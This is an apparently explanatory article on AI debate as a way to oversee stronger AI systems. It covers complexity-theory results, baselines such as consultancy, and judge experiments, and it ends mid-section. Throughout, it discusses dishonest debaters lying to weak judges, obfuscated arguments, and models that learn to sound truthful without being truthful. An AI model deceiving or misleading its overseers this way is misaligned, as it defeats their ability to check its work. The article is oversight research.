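# Which tasks favor AI debate: predictions from complexity theory and the experiments that test them

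## The debate game and the complexity terms

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge who is weaker than either of them and decides which one is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed this as a training method. The winning debater gets the reward, and the hope is that over many debates honesty turns out to be the winning strategy.

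The judge in the debate game is weak because the human supervisors it represents will be weak too. Developers already train language models on human ratings of their output (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when raters can't, training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. In other cases raters could tell, but checking would be too expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but nobody can afford to have experts read an entire contract for each training example.

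Research into ways around these difficulties is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets a strict requirement that the oversight stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Debate is one of several candidates, and none has much of a track record. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. The case for debate therefore rests on theorems and experiments, which are described in rather different terms.

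### From question to verdict

In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

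Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge can compare two destinations but hasn't thought of every relevant fact. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins.

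The debate ends when one side sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels certain. The judge may have thought Bali was obviously right after the opening answers, and then Alaska after the passport objection.

The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, such as the beaches, the mild Alaskan summer and the month. Each statement answers the one before it, so a debate follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. The reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which no judge could read. But strong opponents steer toward the points that matter, so the line they play out is evidence about the rest. For the same reason, a debater may not change the subject. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead of raising the passport, she should have lost, because Bali would have remained a sufficient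 reply to her original answer.

All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' proposal, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim, which could hold for some questions and judges but not others. If it holds, they hope that play will be honest at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by deviating alone). Training would approach such an equilibrium through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as game-playing programs do in Go.

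After training, the model could just answer questions without debating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would instead keep running the debate when the model is in use, without a human, and accept the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw.

### What debate has to beat

If a judge gets 80 percent of questions right after reading debates, that number means little unless we know how the same judge would have done without them. Experimenters have used several comparisons that are easy to confuse.

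The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) give the judge a question and two possible answers, with no help. When the question is about an article, they test the judge first without the article and then with it. The first test measures how well the judge can guess, and the second measures how well it could do with everything the debaters have. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a variant in which the judge sees a stronger model's proposed solution, with no further argument for it, and marks it correct or incorrect. This is closer to what an automated grader does during training.

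In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer before the same judge. Michael and colleagues introduced the baseline under that name, and in their version a coin flip decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has one expert who can't be trusted and who tries to mislead half the time. Because the coin flip assigns the side, the judge learns nothing from which answer the consultant defends.

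Open consultancy lets the consultant choose which answer to defend. If the consultant knows the right answer to 90 percent of the questions and the judge believes whatever it argues, the judge scores 50 percent when a coin flip assigns the answer and 90 percent when the consultant defends what it believes. A protocol may therefore beat ordinary consultancy only because ordinary consultancy makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and Elasky and colleagues make open consultancy their main comparison.

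Open consultancy has its own drawback. The credulous judge's 90 percent accuracy comes entirely from the consultant, and the judge catches none of the consultant's mistakes. Those mistakes matter most for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Kenton and colleagues therefore also report the judge's accuracy separately for questions where the consultant chose the wrong answer.

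Debate also has open forms. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it. Elasky and colleagues go further by letting a critic either agree or disagree with a proposer's solution, so neither has to argue for something it thinks is false. This is closer to the original rules, under which both debaters may give the same answer. Many experiments depart from those rules by assigning opposite sides.

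### Hidden evidence and visible tasks

An experiment also needs a judge who is worse than the debaters at something. In 2018 that was hard to arrange because AI systems were mostly worse than people. Irving and colleagues proposed showing the debaters something the judge cannot see, so that the debaters have more knowledge than the judge instead of better reasoning.

Michael and colleagues built a hidden-evidence task of this kind from science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. The debaters read the story, but the judge does not. Each statement can be at most 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software checks are verbatim. This check is essential because debate can work with hidden material only if the parts the debaters reveal are guaranteed to be genuine. For example, two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if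 nobody ever uncovers the coin.

In a visible task, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well. For example, the judge might be a small language model that sees a programming problem and a proposed program, while larger models argue over whether the program is correct. Quoting the problem or the program can't settle the dispute, so an argument helps only if it directs the judge to something the judge can check, such as an input on which the program gives the wrong output.

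A gain on the first kind of task may come from the debaters finding the right passage, but this can't explain a gain on the second. Complexity theory mostly describes the visible case, where the judge has the question but too little time to work out the answer. That lack of time may not be the disadvantage that will matter, however. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. A judge who lacks those facts is in a similar position to one in a hidden-evidence task, but without the certified quotations.

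### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input, usually written $n$. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of $n$ steps, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, or 10,000 when $n$ is 100. A search through $2^n$ possibilities takes about $10^{30}$ steps at the same size. Theorists call polynomial-time algorithms efficient and slower ones, such as this search, inefficient. The convention has exceptions, since an algorithm that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient, but Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it has matched practice often enough for the field to be comfortable with it.

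P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is checking whether a number is the product of two others, such as whether 391 equals 17 times 23.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, 17 is a witness that 391 has a factor between 2 and 20, and one division confirms it. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is also in NP, because a filled grid is quick to check however long it took to find. The definition doesn't require a witness for "no", so there may be no short proof that a puzzle has no solution.

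Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but the question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin reported on it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

Irving and colleagues use the two classes as an analogy for supervision. P corresponds to tasks that a person can do, and so can demonstrate to a machine. NP corresponds to tasks that a person can't do but can judge on sight, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. Harder tasks have answers whose flaws a person would not notice without help, and in still harder tasks the flaws themselves have to be argued for.

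PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether there are more than $k$ prime numbers of at most $n$ digits. A program can test the numbers one at a time, reusing the same memory, and count the primes. It needs memory for little more than the current number and the counter, but it runs for about $10^n$ rounds. PSPACE contains NP because a program can try every possible witness in the same way, erasing each one before trying the next. It also contains the problem of deciding which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A player can force a win if "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that...". A debate has the same structure, and the first theorem about debate concerns PSPACE.

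### Oracles, completeness and soundness

These classes require an exact definition of a correct answer, but nobody can write a program to decide "is this clause fair to the tenant?" Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such questions with an oracle, which answers a query with yes or no in a single step. The algorithm can use the answers but cannot inspect how the oracle produces them. In their model, the oracle mainly represents human judgment, and it may be random, just as a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

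Debaters and judge can both query the oracle, at very different prices. When a debater queries it, a model is predicting from its training what a person would say. When the judge queries it, someone has to ask an actual person. The number of queries the judge makes is therefore the cost of the protocol in human labor. (In some theorems a query is instead one look by the judge at a single bit of the transcript, the step-by-step record of a computation or argument.)

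Complexity papers call the debaters provers and the judge a verifier. Completeness and soundness define whether a protocol works. Here Alice argues "yes" and Bob argues "no". The protocol has completeness $c$ if, whenever the true answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to say yes with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does. It has soundness $s$ if, whenever the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge says yes at or below $s$, whatever Alice does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require $c$ to be above one half and $s$ below it, and they put no limit on the dishonest side's computing time.

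To prove that a Sudoku has a solution, Alice can write out a filled grid for the judge to check. A real solution always passes, so $c$ is 1, and if there is no solution, no grid passes, so $s$ is 0. A protocol needs both completeness and soundness, because a judge who says yes to everything achieves perfect completeness but has $s$ equal to 1. $c$ and $s$ need not be close to 1 and 0. If the honest side wins two times in three, the majority verdict of 101 independent repetitions is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

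### Why a theorem does not name a dataset

Sorting benchmarks into these classes does not tell us where debate should help. One reason is that the classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Any finite list of questions, such as the 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that Elasky and colleagues test, has a trivial fast algorithm, which is to look up the answers in a table. So no dataset is "in PSPACE but not in P". Aaronson lists this among the standard criticisms of complexity theory: statements about growth need not imply anything about the sizes people care about, and no finite amount of data can confirm or refute them.

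The classes also describe worst cases. A problem can be hard in general even though a good rule of thumb solves the instances that come up in practice, and then the judge needs no help. People can also make mistakes on problems that are in P, such as long multiplication done in a hurry.

Theorems about debate also assume that the honest debater follows its prescribed strategy perfectly and that the judge carries out a fixed procedure without error. Kenton and colleagues note that the guarantees apply only once training against the judge's verdicts has converged, whereas in their own experiments they prompted existing models to play the roles. Developers had already trained those models to be honest, which may make them poor liars, so an honest debater could win for reasons unrelated to the game. Human judges are prone to belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion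 already seems true.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", but that is not a reason to ignore them. Aaronson replies to the critics that science only ever has approximate theories, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best one available has to explain why. But a prediction about reading comprehension or code also requires an assumption about which of the theorem's conditions that task, with those debaters and that judge, comes close to meeting, and no theorem establishes that assumption.

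## Debaters with unlimited computation

The best theoretical argument that competition between debaters helps a judge answer questions it couldn't answer alone comes from a simplified version of the debate game. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, $H$, which reads the question and what the debaters have written, then outputs yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing time and play perfectly, so if debate fails on some question, the fault is in the judge or the rules.

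### Adding moves

A judge with no debaters computes its own answer, $H(q)$, to the question $q$. It can decide exactly the questions in P this way.

If one AI, Alice, writes a message $x$ before the judge decides, the judge can decide the questions in NP. The answer is "yes" if some message convinces the judge, and that message is a witness.

Some questions have no obvious witness. Suppose the judge can compare any two vacation destinations, and the question is whether the best one in the world is abroad. Alice can name Bali, but no short message could compare Bali with everywhere else. A second debater solves this problem. Bob replies with a place he thinks is better, and the judge compares the two. If the best destination is abroad, Alice names it and Bob has no winning reply. If it is at home, Bob names it and beats any foreign place that Alice picked. Alice can therefore force a win exactly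 when there is an $x$ such that, for every $y$, the judge says yes:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Questions of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2$P, which contains NP. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the classes for each fixed number of moves form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

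The judge doesn't need more skill as the game gets longer. A novice at Go can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, over polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. Their proof is two sentences long because it relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE question is equivalent to a formula that alternates "there is" and "for every". The argument for that result also has the structure of a debate.

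A program that uses at most $S$ bits of memory has only $2^S$ possible snapshots, where a snapshot is the complete contents of its memory at one moment. If the program returns to an earlier snapshot, it repeats itself forever, so a program that stops must do so within $2^S$ steps. Alice claims that the program ends with the answer yes. The judge cannot run it for that long, so Alice writes down the snapshot from halfway through. She now claims that the program gets from the start to this snapshot, and from this snapshot to the end. Bob picks one of these two claims to dispute, Alice writes down the snapshot halfway through that part, and so on. After $S$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run.

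If Alice's original claim is true, she writes the true snapshot every time and can defend whichever half Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever she writes, because the claim would be true if both halves were. Bob picks a false half every time, until Alice is defending a single step that the program does not take. With 100 bits of memory, the program may run for about $10^{30}$ steps, but the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge reads around 10,000 bits.

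Debate with these rules also cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. An algorithm can work through all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and find out which side can force a win, so DEBATE = PSPACE.

How much this adds to the judge's own abilities depends on the unproved conjecture that P differs from PSPACE. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time judge could decide all of these questions without debaters. Almost nobody believes they are equal, and a proof that P differs from NP would rule it out. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it by a point when they proved VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP.

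Competition can also help judges far weaker than $H$. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, studies a judge whose memory and number of coin tosses don't grow with the length of the input. Alone, such a judge can't tell whether a text contains as many a's as b's, but with two computationally unlimited debaters it can decide every problem in P with an arbitrarily small risk of error.

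Gezer's debaters simulate a machine with several heads that read different places in the input at once. Alice reports what every head reads, while the judge secretly tracks only one head. If Alice misreports a reading and the judge misses it, Bob concedes the round, and the judge starts again with a new secret choice of head. If the machine has four heads, the judge has at least a 1 in 8 chance of catching a lie in each round, by Gezer's bound. Thirty-five rounds then bring the error below 1 percent and use 70 coin tosses, regardless of the input's length.

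### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate halving with a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add and can test a single number for primality, but doesn't have time to test every number in the range.

Alice must say how many primes lie in each half, and her two numbers must add up to her total. Bob then disputes her count for one half, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

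| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had placed the extra prime elsewhere, Bob would have disputed the count there instead. If she had correctly said six, all her later counts could have been true too, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

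A debate over the number of primes below $2^{100}$ halves the range 100 times. The judge does 100 additions and one primality test, whereas the fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need about $2^{50}$ steps, or roughly $10^{15}$.

But Bob has to know which half contains the error. Suppose he knows that the total is six but not where the primes are, and he disputes the lower half, 0 to 7. Alice's count of four is correct there, so she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob picks halves at random, he has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving at 15. For numbers below $2^{100}$, his chance of finding a single false prime would be 1 in $2^{100}$. To choose reliably, he needs the true count for at least one half at every step, and at the first step each half contains $2^{99}$ numbers. Alice needs the same counts when she is the honest one. The theorem gives both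 debaters unlimited computing time, so they can always compute these counts.

### Cross-examination

Halving takes many rounds. In cross-examination, one debater instead writes out a whole computation at once, and the other points to one wrong step. To defend her claim of seven primes, Alice could write a running count of the primes for every number below 16: one after 2, two after 3, and so on, up to six after 13, six after 14 and seven after 15. Bob answers "15". The judge reads only the entries for 14 and 15, sees that Alice counted 15 as a prime, and tests whether it is.

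This works only if Alice can't change the record once she knows which step Bob is challenging. Writing it all down prevents this, but some records are too long to write, so the judge has to ask her for individual entries, which she could invent to suit the challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define cross-examination so that the judge and both debaters can question copies of a debater that do not communicate with each other. For a language model, a copy can be the same model with the debate's earlier messages removed from its context, so a copy that the judge asks about entry 14 has no access to what Bob said about entry 15.

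Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination to debate in 2020 and, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, showed that it extends debate from PSPACE to all of NEXP. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP. Every "yes" answer has a witness, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Ordinary halving does not work for NEXP because a single snapshot of the checking program's memory could be too large for Alice to write or for the judge to read.

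When the judge can question copies of Alice, nobody has to write the snapshot. Alice chooses a witness and a complete record of how the program checks it. Bob gives the position of a step he says is wrong, which takes about $n$ bits even in a record of $2^n$ steps. The judge then asks fresh copies of Alice for the few entries involved in that step. Each copy sees only the original question and a position, so its answer for that position is always the same, as if Alice had written the record in advance. If the true answer is yes, an honest Alice's record has no wrong step. If it is no, every possible record has a wrong step, and an unlimited Bob can find it.

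In this case, the advantage over a written witness does not depend on a conjecture, because theorists have known since the 1970s that NEXP contains problems outside NP.

### How many bits the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read an entire debate, which could be far too long for a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. Their measure, debate query complexity, applies to a function $f$ that answers yes or no for each $n$-bit input. It is the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge must read to be right every time under the best possible debate protocol. The judge can choose each bit based on those it has already read. The measure does not count the length of the transcript or the work the debaters do.

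The upper bound uses cross-examination on a circuit. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. If a circuit computes $f$, the debate query complexity of $f$ is at most $\log_2(\text{size}) + 3$.

To prove this, let Alice argue that the circuit outputs 1 on the given input. She writes down the value of every gate. If she writes 0 for the output gate, she has contradicted herself and Bob points to that gate. Otherwise Bob looks for a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the true output is 0, there must be such a gate, because otherwise all the values would be correct, including the output. If the true output is 1 and Alice is honest, there is no such gate.

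The judge reads $\log(\text{size})$ bits from Bob to find out which gate he means. It then reads three more bits, which are Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, a little over a million, the judge reads 23 bits. If the circuit doubles in size, the judge reads one more bit, while Alice writes about a million more.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a debate in which the two sides take turns tracing a path from the output gate to one input bit, and the judge reads the whole path. The number of bits the judge reads is the depth of the circuit (the number of gates on its longest path) plus one. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

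No protocol can do much better than cross-examination when the circuit is small. If $f$ depends on all $n$ bits of its input, the judge needs at least $\log n$ queries. Each query has two possible results, so a judge that makes $\ell$ queries can query fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions across all possible debates. If $2^\ell$ is no more than $n$, the judge never reads some input bit in any debate. Changing that bit doesn't affect the game, so the same side can still force a win. But $f$ depends on the bit, so for some input the change flips the right answer, and the protocol gets one of the two cases wrong.

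Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd, depends on every bit, so the judge needs at least 20 queries for a million bits. A circuit of just under a million gates computes parity, so cross-examination needs at most 23 queries. Letting the judge choose queries at random hardly helps. Even if it may err with probability up to one third, it still needs at least $\log n - 3$ queries for $n$ bits.

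The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that a function has debate query complexity $O(\log n)$ if and only if it is in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the algorithm a hint of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length. To show that every function in PSPACE/poly has such a debate, the proof starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. After that debate, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's circuit has $n^c$ gates, the new judge reads $c \log n + 3$ bits.

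In the other direction, a judge that makes $a \log n$ queries can query fewer than $n^a$ different places across all possible runs, so the debaters can skip the messages it would never read. A polynomial-size table then lists everything the judge might do, and this table is the hint.

So any question that debate can decide with a polynomial-time judge can also be decided by a judge who reads only O(log n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. That figure is too low in general. It fits functions such as parity, whose circuits are about as large as their inputs, but the theorem allows any constant in front of the logarithm. If the original judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, the construction takes 63 queries for that input. Repeating the construction doesn't reduce this number, because each repetition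 can add three queries.

It is difficult to establish whether harder functions need more queries than parity. A proof that some function needs $\log n + 6$ queries would also prove that its circuits have at least $8n$ gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote, the best such bound for an explicit problem was about $5n$. An OpenAI model has since proved a bound that grows faster than linearly for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all earlier bounds of this kind were linear. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) proved that the bound carries over to circuits with two-input gates. This does not show that element distinctness needs more queries, since a judge may be able to check a large circuit with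 very few.

### Conditions on the judge, the evidence and the debaters

These theorems require a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge in the prime debate believes that 15 is prime, Alice wins with her claim of seven. A low average error rate protects little against this, because Alice chooses where to put the false prime. If the judge is wrong about one number in a billion and Alice knows which one, she will ask about that number.

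Irving and colleagues think there is some threshold of judging ability above which debate is limited mainly by the AI systems, and they leave open whether people are above it. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge may not know what the terms mean but can still see whether the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Alice can't keep moving to new objections, because she has said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, since people may be bad at checking statements full of words they don't understand.

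The prime debate also depends on counts adding up, so that a wrong total means a wrong count in one of the halves. Many human judgments combine different lines of evidence in ways that nobody can write as a sum. Irving and colleagues suggest letting one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but they are not sure this gives the right result when the evidence doesn't combine in a simple way.

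As in hidden-evidence tasks, the evidence must also be impossible to fake. In the circuit debate, some gates take their values directly from the input, and the judge looks those bits up in the input itself. If the judge had to rely on Alice's copy, she could change one bit and fill in every gate correctly for the altered input, and Bob would find no wrong gate to point to.

Halving a simulation works only if each step has one correct result. Suppose Alice claims that 100 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. The whole sequence has a probability of 1 in $2^{100}$, but each toss is plausible, so Bob has no wrong step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, removes the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

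The debaters need to be about equally strong, since an Alice who is much better than Bob may tell lies he can't refute. Training one model against itself keeps them evenly matched, but it doesn't make either side play perfectly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that without optimal play, debate reaches only a smaller class than PSPACE on problems that a polynomial-time human can verify. Irving and colleagues hope that nearly optimal debaters would still be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

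Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the logarithmic bound survives when the debaters have limited computing time, and whether debates between real language models show anything like it. With limited computing time, Bob may be sure that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to dispute. Alice can then win with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither debater can find.

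## Honest debaters with limited computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper addresses this gap between the debaters in the theorems and real ones. If a theorem gives the honest debater unlimited computing time, a protocol can satisfy it even if the honest debater wins only by searching through every possible solution, which no language model can do. Such a theorem also can't rule out that lying becomes easier than being honest once both debaters have limited computing time.

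The honest debater must therefore be able to win in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may use as much time as it likes. The earlier theorems needed debaters of about equal strength. Here, a far stronger dishonest debater still loses, as long as the honest one has enough computation for its own part.

### Three costs

The theorems concern a computation that people could in principle carry out step by step. It takes $T$ steps, uses $S$ bits of memory, and at some steps queries the oracle, with queries of up to $l$ bits. For a language model, the computation is a set of instructions in ordinary language, and a query is a question for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. Alice claims that the computation ends in yes, and Bob disputes it. (The standard methods for checking a single untrusted AI fail when a computation can query an arbitrary oracle, which is why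 there are two.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate protocol doubly efficient if both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. The honest debater must run in time polynomial in the length of the input. The judge's running time must be at most proportional to the lengths of the input and of one query. The number of oracle queries the judge makes must grow more slowly than the length of the input, and should ideally stay constant.

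The protocols in their three main theorems require the following resources, where $O(T \log T)$ means at most a constant times $T \log T$. The number $K$ measures how sensitive the computation is to small changes in human opinion.

| Theorem | Human answers | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, halving | always the same | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(S \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
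| 5.3, cross-examination | always the same | $O(T \log T)$ | $O(l \log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| 6.2, coin flipping | vary at random | $O(K^2 T \log T)$ | $O(K^2 + l \log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

Limiting the honest debater's computation makes debate much less powerful in theory. Debate with unlimited debaters can decide any question in PSPACE, but a doubly efficient protocol can decide only questions that an efficient algorithm with the same oracle could answer alone. This is because a debate between the two honest debaters takes polynomial time and the one who is right wins more often than not, so running the debate is itself an efficient algorithm for the question. Debate in this model saves human labor, since people might have to make only one judgment instead of the million they might need to carry out the computation themselves.

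### When everyone gives the same answer

The first two theorems assume that a query always gets the same answer, whoever answers it.

Theorem 5.1 uses the halving protocol from the PSPACE proof, in which Bob had trouble knowing which half contained the error. Here he can find out by running the first half himself. If his snapshot differs from Alice's, he disputes the first half, and if it is the same, the error must be in the second. Each round is half as long as the one before, so he runs fewer than $T$ steps in all. The factor $\log T$ comes from keeping track of positions in the memory. Bob could use this method in a dispute over the number of primes below a million, but not below $2^{100}$.

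For a computation with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the debate lasts about 20 rounds, and the judge reads about 20 snapshots, or 20,000 bits. The judge then checks one step, which requires asking a person at most one question. If the computation keeps more in memory, such as the full text of a contract, the judge must read proportionally more.

Theorem 5.3 avoids this by using cross-examination. Bob runs the computation himself to find the wrong step, and the judge reads only that step's input bits. With queries of 5,000 bits, or about 600 characters, and a million steps, the judge's time is on the order of 100,000. Doubling the steps raises that time by 5 percent. (The 23 queries in the circuit debate were bits the judge read, not questions to people.) For a contract, the theorem means a rater has to judge only one passage, however long the contract is.

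### When people disagree

People often disagree on questions like whether a clause is fair. Theorem 6.2 models human judgment as a random process in which a randomly chosen person answers each query, so each query has some probability of getting a yes.

With random answers, no single transcript is the correct one, so Bob can't find a mistake by comparing Alice's transcript with his own. This was the problem with Alice's claim that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. The solution is to make her state a probability at every step, and then to draw the outcome in a way that neither side controls. A step goes as follows:

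1. Alice states the probability $\hat{p}$ that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the earlier bits that this step depends on.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another.
3. They add the two numbers and, if the sum is 1 or more, subtract 1.
4. If the result is at most $\hat{p}$, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
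5. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate.

If Bob accepts every step, the last bit is the verdict and the judge consults no one. If he stops the debate at a step, the judge puts only that step's query to many people and compares $\hat{p}$ with the share who say yes. Bob wins if the gap is too large. Otherwise, Alice wins.

Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. They add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1. If one of the numbers is uniformly random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is uniformly random too, so a single honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair. The copies don't communicate, so a dishonest debater can't choose its number based on the other one.

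Alice therefore can't choose to get 100 heads in a row. She could claim that heads has a probability of 0.99, but then Bob stops the debate and the judge tosses the coin. Bob gains nothing by stopping an honest debate, because the tosses will almost certainly agree with Alice's number.

### The Lipschitz condition

Alice can still tell small lies. If she overstates a probability by less than the judge can detect, Bob has no good reason to stop, and over a million steps such lies could add up. Theorem 6.2 therefore applies only to computations in which they don't add up to much. A computation $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at the oracle $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$ and every input $x$,

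$$\left|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\right|$$

The right side contains the largest difference between the two oracles on any single query $z$. If no oracle probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that the computation ends in yes changes by less than $K$ points. A small $K$ therefore means that the computation is stable.

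Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the average of a population's yes-or-no answers with their parity, which is whether the number of yeses is odd. Small errors in the answers barely change the average but can flip the parity. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the expected average shifts by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the parity is wrong 43 percent of the time. At worst, the error from every step carries through to the result in full, so any computation of $T$ steps satisfies the condition with $K$ of about $T$.

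They argue that it is reasonable to require a small $K$. Estimates of what people think always contain small errors, and if those errors can change the result, the result wouldn't mean much even if real people had answered every query.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which designs proofs for a single AI, has a similar robustness requirement that the output stay the same if a small number of human answers change. A computation can meet either condition without meeting the other. One that outputs a single person's answer to a single question has a $K$ of about 1, but changing that answer changes the output. If instead a million and one people vote, each with a 50.5 percent chance of saying yes, changing 1,000 of their answers would almost never change the majority. But if everyone's chance falls by one point, to 49.5 percent, an almost certain yes becomes an almost certain no, so $K$ is at least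 100.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests building in redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This can also lower $K$ if people mostly agree. If each person's chance of saying yes falls from 90 to 89 percent, the chance that a majority of nine people say yes falls by only about 0.05 percentage points. The extra people add little work, because the debaters only have to predict their answers and the judge still checks a single query.

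### Why the queries grow as $K^2$

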